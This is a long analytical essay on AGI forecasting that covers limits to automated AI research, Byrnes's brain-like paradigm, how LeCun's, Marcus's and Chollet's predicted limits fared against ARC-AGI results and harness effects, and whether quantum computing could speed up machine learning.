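If coding were half of the work and AI made coding ten times faster, the work overall would go only 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double the speed.

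For the feedback to sustain itself, each improvement in AI must also speed up research by more than the difficulty of the next improvement rises. If a better model makes researchers 20% faster but the next step takes 50% more work, that step takes 25% longer than the last one, and progress slows down. Nothing Anthropic has reported in these documents shows whether research meets this condition. The company places itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising but people still decide the direction, as The Decoder reports, which is well short of a loop that runs by itself.

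Finding a new paradigm may also be especially hard to automate. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement could stall unless the means of judging results improve as quickly as the systems do. In their examples of AI that discovers algorithms, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs that a computer can score automatically. A candidate to replace the transformer would take far more computing power to score if its advantage appears only in a very large training run. Automated researchers may therefore be better for some time at refining the transformer than at replacing it.

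Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that, depending on the rest of the model, the link between algorithmic gains and scale could support an argument either for or against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software at a runaway pace.

### Byrnes and the brain-like paradigm

Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, doubts that language models will discover the paradigm that replaces them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he compares their role in that search to PyTorch's. PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, is useful to researchers but does not do the research. Like Alexander, Byrnes thinks a new paradigm could arrive fairly soon, but he expects it to break with the scaling trend and need very little computing power.

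His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly the same layout. He thinks that it runs one general learning algorithm, and that this algorithm must be fairly simple because its design has to fit in the genome. The same brain that evolved on the savannah later invented farming and rockets. He concludes that such an algorithm exists and that somebody could discover it, although nobody yet knows how it works.

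In his view, language models lack this algorithm because they get most of their abilities from imitating human text. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he imagines sealing millions of them in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data. People in a similar position invented language, science and the modern economy. He doubts the models would, because they cannot keep building new concepts into their frozen parameters. He expects that a model trained on its own conclusions would also absorb its mistakes, reason from them and get worse over time. A reader objected that developers could check the conclusions against experiments and human reviewers before training on them. That seems a fair reply, though progress would then be limited again by how much people can check.

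Byrnes had said that language models would plateau, but in the interview he withdrew the word "plateau" and conceded that their abilities would have surprised him. He has not changed his main claim, and wrote in the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) that language models cannot figure things out over long periods as people do, "not now and not ever". He also admitted that he finds it tricky to turn this claim into predictions about what future models will fail to do, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

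Byrnes thinks the new algorithm could reach human level from scratch with a thousandth of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4. That is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 23 days on ten H100 chips at peak speed. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a human brain performs nearly 50 times as much computation by the age of 30. Byrnes must therefore think that the brain does less useful computation than Carlsmith estimated, or that a machine could learn from much less experience than a person needs.

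Byrnes also expects the transition to be abrupt. Language models gain useful abilities early through imitation, but a brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding by itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting that far. Once the method did anything impressive, he guesses that reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years.

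Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputed this in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the first version of any new paradigm to be crude, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. Developers would run it on enormous clusters and probably combine it with language models, so it would become useful well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Programs took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go, and he estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play at Go takes 30 to 300 times more computing power. He adds that language models also have a simple core, explainable in about 30 pages, but still took years of research.

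Byrnes later looked for support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. If researchers get close to the best version of an idea that quickly, a brain-like algorithm might mature quickly as well. He does not consider this strong evidence and says he has never trained a language model. His figure also leaves out longer context windows and training in reasoning, which he counts separately and calls important. A new paradigm could also need additions that take a long time to develop.

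In June 2025, Byrnes said that the next paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050. Spreading the probability evenly would put a little over a quarter of it before the end of 2035, close to the 30% that Lindy's law gives for a shift the size of deep learning with a two-year delay. He and Alexander disagree about how much warning there would be. Alexander expects a new paradigm to continue the existing trend, so forecasters could extrapolate to it. Byrnes expects it to look like a minor research topic until two years or less before superintelligence, so the lack of a visible promising candidate in 2033 would be only weak evidence against AGI by 2035.

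## How the claimed limits have fared against newer systems

Byrnes finds it hard to turn his doubts about language models into testable predictions. LeCun, Marcus and Chollet have been more specific, and some of their claims are now old enough to check. Newer systems have overcome most of the particular limits they described, usually within a few years. But developers often did so with methods not yet in use when the critics wrote, so it is debatable who was right.

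### The object on the pushed table

In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said he thought no language model would ever learn the common-sense fact that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. "There's no text in the world I believe that explains this," he said, adding that even a "GPT-5000" was "never gonna learn about this". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, correctly answered a question about what happens to the object. It probably did not learn the answer from the interview, because most of its training data ended in September 2021.

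LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone writes such things down, but he mistakenly assumed that a model could learn only what some text explains. People often write about trays, carts and ships' cabins, and a model can presumably infer the general rule from what happens to the things in or on them.

Other claims in the same interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, have held up better. LeCun said that no AI system had as much common sense as a house cat, and that nobody had really succeeded in training a machine to represent the visual world by watching video. V-JEPA 2, which uses his own approach, has since made a start on learning from video. He also contrasted a teenager learning to drive with self-driving systems that could not learn to drive properly from millions of hours of simulated practice. He repeated the driving example in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's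 *Yann Lecun*, but he had first used it before GPT-4, so he did not invent it to replace the example that failed. However, the failed claim was about what a machine can learn from text, which matters more than driving if AGI means cognitive work.

### Marcus's wall

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. He set no test or date, so whether he was right depends on which of his claims one checks. The title suggests that progress would soon stop, but models kept improving. One example is their performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that non-experts mostly get wrong even with half an hour of access to Google. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 answered 70% correctly, about as many as people with PhDs in the relevant field.

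The article's claims were more careful than its title. In it, Marcus had already objected that the scaling laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever" and did not measure "genuine comprehension", and he repeated both objections in 2025. By February 2025 he thought events had proved him right about pure scaling. The investor Marc Andreessen had said in November 2024 that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had acknowledged a debate about whether the scaling laws had hit a wall. Neither remark was a measurement, but developers did change what they were scaling, and began putting much more computation into training models to reason and letting them reason for longer.

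Marcus expected this to help mainly in mathematics and programming, and the most spectacular results since then have come from such fields. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The job tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied are a better test of his prediction, because experienced workers had to judge the output. Success on those tasks rose by about ten points in just over a year. AI therefore also improved outside mathematics and programming, though less dramatically.

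### The first two versions of Chollet's test

Chollet's puzzles allow a cleaner comparison, because he published the test before anyone knew how to pass it. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first competition in 2020 with about 20%. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in training compute.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best score on the ARC benchmark's private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% that year, partly through test-time training, in which a network briefly trains on the examples in a puzzle before answering it. The paper called ARC "the most important unsolved AI benchmark in the world" and said it remained unbeaten as of 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored 87.5% using a very large amount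 of computation, passing the competition's target of 85%.

The second version, released in March 2025, uses the same coloured grids but requires more steps of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds for a puzzle in this version, compared with 30 for the first, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Knoop founded. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which tightly limited computing power, scored 24%. Commercial models had no such limits, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in spring 2026 that frontier models passed the existing tests easily.

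Some of this success may come from practice on similar puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of them, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. The model would then have seen something close to almost any puzzle in the test. The foundation believes that frontier models did learn from such data, whether or not their developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned the test. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in Chollet's puzzles.

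A small experiment at Cognizant supports this suspicion. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a 75-million-parameter transformer, trained from scratch on ARC data for a few hours on one H100, solved about 76% of the first version's public puzzles. It scored only about 17% on the second version. Nobody would call this model generally intelligent, so passing the first version is weaker evidence of general intelligence than Chollet once hoped. After o3's result, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also questioned whether the test was suitable for measuring intelligence at all.

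### What an ARC-AGI-3 task asks

The third version, which the foundation released on 25 March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. In an invented example, one key moves a block, touching a striped shape changes the block's colour, and the level ends when a block of the right colour fills a gap. The player has to work all this out by trial and error, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

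The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI finishes it in a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap for an AI that is much faster than people. Finishing in twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and finishing in ten times as many earns 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves that reach the game count. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished levels score zero.

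The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it, which was the foundation's condition for keeping a game. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the easier, public set of games.

No frontier model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test was released. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%, while the ARC Prize Foundation's April paper listed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Between the two publications, the foundation relaxed its scoring by changing the baseline from the second-best human player to the median. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test.

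| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Best competition entry | about 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | 1 | o3 | 87.5% |
| November 2025 | 2 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
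| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

### Why Astra has two scores

A harness is the program that runs a model through a test. It shows the model each frame of the game and passes on the model's move. It also determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see, which turned out to matter a great deal.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple games when it could finish *Pokémon FireRed*. It found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the record was summarized when it grew too long (a method called compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%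 to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both arrangements. On the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting. On the provider's harness, which preserves hidden reasoning and uses compaction, it scored 99.9% at a slightly lower setting. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

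The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the provider's harness even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best standard result of 62.7%. Astra had so little reasoning to preserve at that setting that much of the gain presumably came from keeping a usable record of the game. The article also corrects a comparison The Next Web had helped to spread, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

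Astra's efficiency surprised the designers, who had expected that an AI might solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person. On the provider's harness, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

### Whether the system around the model counts

One could object that the 99.9% score belongs to Astra plus OpenAI's software rather than to Astra alone. The foundation took roughly this view at launch, when it argued that a real AGI would not need outside help with new tasks. It had good evidence for this. Researchers at Duke University studied a few of the games and wrote a harness that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model stayed at 0% on another because the strategy they had supplied didn't carry over.

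OpenAI's memory features, by contrast, contain nothing about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so in this respect OpenAI's harness is closer to the human test than the standard harness is. The software company behind Strands Agents makes a similar claim for its own general-purpose harness, and reports a score of 99.95% with Opus 5, whose official score is 30.2%. Nobody independent seems to have checked this result. If it holds up, most of the difference between the two models' official scores may come from how well they take notes.

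Better memory management doesn't change the architecture, learning method or hardware, so it falls within the current paradigm. The paradigm's boundary also moves over time. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that chain-of-thought reasoning began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The ARC Prize Foundation expected the best general harnesses to be built into models too.

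Marcus and Chollet could still argue that the whole system has become the kind of hybrid they wanted. In its notes, Astra reduced each game to a compact set of symbols and rules. One note lists, in order, three changes to make to two of a game's mechanisms. With another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. This resembles Chollet's program synthesis, and ARC Prize now describes frontier systems as "neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic". But a neural network wrote these rules, at least for small worlds in which the rules are simple and never change. People did not write them by hand or design a separate symbolic engine for the games.

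### What still supports the critics

Reliability is the clearest remaining weakness. METR measures it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and fitting a curve to show how a model's success rate falls on tasks that take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It has grown from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, or about eight doublings in three years.

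A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. In November 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. Even with an independent 80% chance of success on each task, a project that depends on ten tasks would succeed only about 11% of the time if nobody caught the failures. Checking and retrying can raise that rate considerably, but only if a person or system can recognise the mistakes. Marcus has called unreliability a core problem for years, and the measurements still partly support him, although the 80% horizon has been growing too.

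The games also provide little evidence against Karpathy's complaint about learning on the job. Astra learns within a game by keeping a record, but its parameters do not change, and finishing one game doesn't make it better at the next. It is unclear how much weight forecasters should give this, because the critics disagree about its importance. In the 2022 interview, LeCun listed continual learning among problems he did not consider fundamental, and he expected such problems to become obsolete, useless or easy once machines could learn world models.

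Open-ended research is harder to test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. It says that paradigm-shifting innovation by machines is "still well outside our reach" and that people remain the bottleneck. The paper contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is not tied to what a person knows. That seems too strong, since a person who knows no chemistry also reasons badly about chemistry. But choosing a question nobody has posed and recognising a good answer without a checker are important parts of research that the games do not measure.

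The critics have not treated the 2026 results as a refutation. Before Astra, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. His foundation, ARC Prize, calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings and the real world does not. ARC Prize had also warned at launch that completing the test would not prove AGI. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. LeCun had not changed his mind either when he spoke in Seoul the month after Astra's result.

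### Whether reasoning models were the missing paradigm

The critics' record depends heavily on how one classifies reasoning models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls pretraining on ever more data the dominant paradigm from 2019 to 2024 and treats reasoning models as a new one. On this reading, Chollet and Marcus were right that larger pretrained models would not be enough and that a shift was needed. But the shift came quickly, with OpenAI releasing o1 about two and a half years after Marcus's article. That speed counts more against Chollet's old estimate of ten years to AGI, which he has since halved, than against Marcus, who gave no date.

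Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, include reinforcement learning and extra computation in the current paradigm. Reasoning models are still transformers with the same kind of pretraining, and OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further. On this reading, continued scaling overcame the limits, with some of the computation moved to a later stage. Even the foundation's paper describes reasoning as a second *scaling* paradigm.

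Scaling and reinforcement learning are hard to separate because reinforcement learning rewards a model for chains of reasoning that reach the right answer, which works only if the model sometimes reaches it. Earlier models made too many mistakes along the way. Scaling therefore seems to have made this new method possible, even if it could not have replaced it.

An experiment could separate the two readings. Developers would make two versions of one pretrained model, using the same amount of extra computation on each. One version would get only more pretraining, and the other reinforcement learning for reasoning. Both could write out their steps before answering, since a model that must answer immediately is at a disadvantage. The developers would then test both on new kinds of puzzles written after training, and repeat the comparison at several scales. If the version with more pretraining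 caught up at an affordable scale, reasoning training was a shortcut and scaling would have been enough. If it levelled off while the other kept improving, the critics were right that something was missing.

The available evidence leans towards the critics. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the latest base models still did poorly on the first version of the ARC-AGI test in March 2026, after years of scaling. But those models answered without extended reasoning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of extended reasoning.

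The next claimed limit to be tested may be the inability to learn on the job. If models with frozen parameters steadily improve at a job over several months because larger versions make better use of their notes, scaling will have removed another supposed limit. If they stay at the level of a new employee until someone finds a way to update the parameters safely, and then improve suddenly, developers will again have needed a new learning method.

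## Whether quantum computers would speed up machine learning

Developers could try a new learning method on the chips they already own, but a quantum computer would need its own learning algorithms. Dettmers had none to offer in 2020, though other researchers have proposed many. Some would provably save enormous amounts of memory or measurement, but nobody has shown that any would train a large neural network faster than ordinary chips.

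### Why superposition does not mean trying every answer

With n qubits, a quantum computer can apply a test to 2^n candidate answers in one run, but measuring the qubits yields only one of them. If all the candidates have equal weight, the result is no better than a random guess. Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, considers the belief that quantum computers try every answer at once such a common mistake that he warns against it at the top of his blog.

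In 1996, Lov Grover found a way to shift the weights towards the right answer when searching an unsorted list. Suppose one of four boxes holds a prize. Each box starts with a weight of 1/2, and squaring the weight gives its probability, 1/4.

1. Test all four boxes in superposition, and flip the sign of the weight on the box that passes. The weights are now 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. Their squares have not changed, so measuring at this point would still be a guess.
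2. Reflect every weight about the average, which is 1/4. A weight of 1/2 becomes 0, and the weight of −1/2 becomes 1.

A measurement now finds the prize with certainty after a single test. On a list of N items, each round adds at most about 2/√N to the right answer's weight, so the search takes about 0.8 × √N rounds. For a million items that is 785 rounds, while checking them one by one takes half a million tests on average. This speedup is quadratic, and researchers proved in 1997 that no quantum algorithm can do better at this task (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*).

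### When a quadratic speedup would pay off

A quantum computer needs fewer steps for such a search, but each step is much slower, largely because of error correction. Suppose a classical cluster makes C tests per second and a quantum computer makes Q. The two take equally long when

N / C = √N / Q

which happens after C / Q² seconds. On any search that takes less time than this, the cluster wins.

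A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips performs about 10^20 operations per second at peak speed. If a quantum computer performed 10^4 error-corrected steps per second, and a test took one step on either machine, the quantum computer would take 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years, to catch up with the cluster. The cluster would have made 10^32 tests by then.

The quantum computer's speed is a guess, and because the formula squares it, a wrong guess would greatly change the crossover time. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) assumes 10 nanoseconds for the most expensive type of quantum step, or 10^8 steps per second. That would bring the crossover down to under three hours. However, a realistic test takes far more than one step. If it takes a million steps on both machines, the crossover comes a million times later,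 after about 320 years at the faster speed and 32 billion years at the slower one.

Running machines in parallel also speeds up classical computers more than quantum ones. Ten thousand classical computers can divide a list among them and finish 10,000 times sooner. Ten thousand quantum computers would finish only 100 times sooner, because the number of steps each needs shrinks only with the square root of its share. On one-step tests, the slower quantum computer would catch up with one H100 after about four months. Catching up with the whole cluster in the same time would take one quantum computer per chip.

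Wolf and colleagues cite two earlier analyses that reached similar conclusions. Ryan Babbush and colleagues found that a quadratic speedup is unlikely to survive the cost of error correction when the classical method can run in parallel. Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer concluded in 2023 that many proposed applications need a speedup better than quadratic, along with very little data going in and out. At the slower quantum speed, a better speedup would make an enormous difference:

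| Steps the quantum computer needs | Crossover, one-step tests | Crossover, million-step tests |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of N | 32,000 years | 32 billion years |
| Cube root of N | 2.8 hours | 320 years |
| Fourth root of N | 22 seconds | 250 days |

Microsoft (2020) announced that its researcher Robin Kothari, working with Aaronson and two others, had proved that quantum algorithms for unstructured problems in general can at best reduce the number of queries to roughly the fourth root of what a classical algorithm needs. For plain search, the limit is still the square root.

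Ordinary neural network training follows the slope of the error downhill and tries almost none of the possible weight settings, so it is not a plain search. Even a tiny network of 1,000 weights, each either on or off, has 2^1000 possible settings, and Grover's algorithm would need about 10^150 rounds to search them. The algorithm fits Chollet's program synthesis better. In the earlier invented example, it would need about 785,000 rounds to search the trillion six-step programs. But the neural network that suggested plausible steps had already cut the list to 15,625 programs. A quantum computer could search those in about 100 rounds, but a classical computer could also search a list that short easily.

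### What the Aaronson–Ambainis proof rules out

Some quantum speedups are exponential. Peter Shor's factoring algorithm works by finding the period of a repeating sequence, and it is fast only because the sequence is guaranteed to repeat. In work that began in 2008, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that exponential speedups always need some such guarantee, at least for yes-or-no questions. Turturean proved this in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (November 2026).

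Consider a quantum algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question about a string of bits by looking up bits T times, possibly in superposition. Its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T. Turturean proved that if such a polynomial has degree d, and its value varies across inputs with variance V, then at least one bit has an influence of (V/d)^7 or more. (A bit's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips.) A classical algorithm can therefore read the most influential bit, fix its value, and look for the next one, until the remaining bits hardly matter. It then knows the quantum algorithm's answer to within an error ε, on all but a fraction δ of inputs, after at most

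(4T)^8 / (ε^14 × δ^8)

lookups. This number can be huge, but it is polynomial in T, so the quantum advantage cannot be exponential.

The proof seems to be sound. Turturean, who works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, disclosed that AI models running on an unreleased Anthropic system produced the mathematics. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, verified the theorem about polynomials. The step from polynomials to quantum algorithms comes from Aaronson and Ambainis's earlier paper. Blanc and colleagues, computer scientists at MIT and Stanford, worked through the proof and published a simplified version. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gives another proof that needs only a special case of one of Turturean's inequalities. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum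 computing problem*, Aaronson does not fully understand the proof but considers it correct. People had reason to be careful, because Aaronson had welcomed an earlier proof, in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein later withdrew.

The theorem has limited bearing on AI. With T = 100 and ε and δ both at 0.1, Turturean's limit is more than 10^42 lookups, so a quantum computer could still be vastly faster in practice. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no questions. Blanc and colleagues mention a search problem, due to Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry, on which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer lookups even though the data are random. Finally, "most inputs" means most strings of random bits, and photographs and sentences are highly structured and make up a vanishing fraction of those. The proof does rule out exponential quantum speedups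 on yes-or-no questions about arbitrary data. To get such a speedup in learning, researchers would have to find structure that a quantum algorithm can exploit, and they have looked hardest in linear algebra.

### Loading the data and reading the answer

Most machine learning comes down to operations on large tables of numbers, or matrices. In 2009, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm, now known as HHL, for solving a system of linear equations Ax = b. If the system has N unknowns, HHL stores the solution in the weights of about log₂ N qubits, so 40 qubits are enough for a trillion unknowns. Its running time grows as

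log(N) × s² × κ² / ε

where s is the number of non-zero entries in each row of A, κ measures how much small errors in the data distort the solution, and ε is the error allowed in the answer. Classical methods take time at least proportional to N, so for large N the quantum advantage looks exponential.

Aaronson pointed out that this depends on several conditions. The machine must be able to load b and look up the entries of A quickly, and s and κ must stay small as N grows. The user must also be content with a summary of the solution, because the qubits hold it only as weights. Reading out all N numbers would take at least about N/ε² runs, or 10^16 runs for a trillion unknowns at 1% accuracy. Researchers usually assume that a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which could look up many stored items in superposition, would load the data, but nobody has built one on a large scale. Zhao, Zlokapa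 and colleagues (*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, 2026) add that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the original problem themselves.

Ewin Tang found another difficulty in 2018, while she was still an undergraduate. Fast quantum loading usually requires the data to be stored in such a way that one can draw an entry at random, with a probability proportional to its square. Tang realised that a classical computer could use the same arrangement. Suppose the task is to multiply two long lists, x and y, entry by entry and add up the products. Draw an entry i in this way from x, calculate

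(y_i / x_i) × (the sum of all the squares in x)

and repeat. The average approaches the right total, often after far fewer draws than there are entries. With methods of this kind, Tang and others matched several quantum algorithms that had seemed exponentially faster, including one for recommending films. As *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) explains, the quantum algorithms keep a polynomial advantage on these tasks, and sometimes a large one.

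### What it would cost to train a network this way

Speeding up one calculation within training would bring only a limited benefit. Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues (2020), in *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the most valuable advance would be to replace the whole training loop with a quantum algorithm, and found that none of the methods they surveyed did so. Junyu Liu and colleagues have since proposed such an algorithm.

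Ordinary training makes thousands of small adjustments, each of which depends on the last. Liu and colleagues write each adjustment as a polynomial in the network's weights. They make the equations linear by treating every product of weights as a separate unknown, then combine many training steps into one system for HHL to solve at once. If the method keeps products of up to three weights, a network with a million weights would need about 10^18 unknowns per step. In principle, fewer than 70 qubits could hold a hundred such steps.

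Wolf and colleagues worked out how long this would take. They assumed that only 100 weights matter in the result, however big the network is, and added the costs in stages:

| What the comparison includes | Network size at crossover | Time at crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations only | 10^3 weights | 10^9 seconds (32 years) |
| Also loading data and reading the result | 10^6 weights | 10^19 seconds (300 billion years) |
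| All of training, against the ordinary method | 10^21 weights | over 10^20 seconds (3 trillion years) |

Most of their assumptions favour the quantum computer. They leave out the time it takes to prepare the special states that its most demanding steps use up, and they give the classical computer only 10^9 operations per second, a millionth of the peak speed of one H100. Against an H100 at peak speed, the network would have to be roughly a million times larger still for the quantum computer to catch up. When they assumed instead that a tenth of the weights matter, the full quantum method did not catch up at any size.

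Wolf and colleagues did make one assumption that disadvantages the quantum computer. They used an older and slower equation solver than Liu and colleagues had in mind, because it was the only one with a published estimate of the resources it would need on error-corrected hardware. A better solver could bring the crossover much closer. But an ordinary computer still has to calculate the slopes that go into the equations, which takes one pass through the whole network. Ordinary training over the same 100 steps takes 100 such passes, so even an instantaneous solver would reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of at most about 100. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows by that much every two years.

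### Quantum circuits that learn by themselves

Another approach is to train a quantum circuit instead of a classical network. Each operation in the circuit has an adjustable angle, and a classical computer tunes the angles to reduce the error, much as it would tune the weights of a network.

Acampora, Ambainis and colleagues (2025), in the European white paper *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence*, name the barren plateau as one of two obstacles. This is a region where adjusting the circuit's angles hardly changes the error. In many circuits, the slope of the error shrinks exponentially as qubits are added. If it halved with each qubit, a 50-qubit circuit would have a slope of about 10^-15. Because each measurement is random, it would take around 10^30 runs to tell which adjustments reduce the error.

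The other obstacle is the lack of an efficient quantum version of backpropagation. In an ordinary network, one backward pass gives the slope for every weight and takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Quantum circuits have no equivalent, because measuring the intermediate values destroys them. The usual method runs the circuit twice for each adjustable angle, so a million angles would require two million runs per adjustment, each repeated many times to average out the randomness.

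Some circuits are simple enough to avoid barren plateaus. But in 2023, Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued that the features that keep the slopes large usually confine the computation to a small part of the space of quantum states, which a classical computer can simulate (sometimes after a few initial measurements on a quantum device). They examined known designs case by case and did not prove that this must always happen, so well-chosen starting angles might still avoid barren plateaus without making the circuit easy to simulate classically.

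*Empirical Scaling Laws of Quantum Vision Transformers* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that combine quantum circuits with transformers improve predictably with size, as language models do. In numerical experiments on image classification, the models' error followed a smooth curve as qubits, layers and training data increased, and extra qubits could make up for fewer classical parameters. These results are encouraging, but a model with fewer parameters does not necessarily train faster, and Li and colleagues say it is poorly understood whether such models offer a practical advantage.

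### The case for quantum AI

The most ambitious recent defence of quantum computing for AI is *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026), published in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Spiropulu and Neven predict that AI will have turned into quantum AI by the time it is a hundred years old, which would be 2056 counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Maria Spiropulu, a Caltech physicist, co-founded a quantum networking company. Neven, whose "law" Dettmers relied on, heads Google's quantum laboratory.

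Spiropulu and Neven's most convincing proposal is to use quantum computers to produce training data. Chemists already train neural networks on calculations of how electrons behave in molecules, but classical computers can do these calculations only approximately when the electrons interact strongly. A quantum computer could do them accurately, and an ordinary network could learn from the results. Google and researchers at Berkeley have used a quantum processor to work out geometric details of small organic molecules from the behaviour of their atomic nuclei. Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend this to proteins that are hard to study by existing methods, such as those bound to a cell membrane.

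Quantum computers would serve here as a laboratory instrument that produces chemistry data, while the AI itself ran on ordinary chips. The data would make the AI a better chemist, perhaps a much better one, but AGI only has to match human chemists, who work without such data.

Quantum computers also have a proven advantage in learning from quantum states. Normally, a scientist measures each copy of a state separately and records the results as ordinary numbers. A quantum computer can take in the states and process them before measuring. In 2022, researchers at Google and several universities showed that for some tasks this requires exponentially fewer examples, and they demonstrated it on the noisy processors of the time. Better classical algorithms cannot close this gap, because measuring the copies separately loses information. The advantage could matter a great deal for future sensors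 and particle detectors, but it does not extend to text, images and video, which are already ordinary data.

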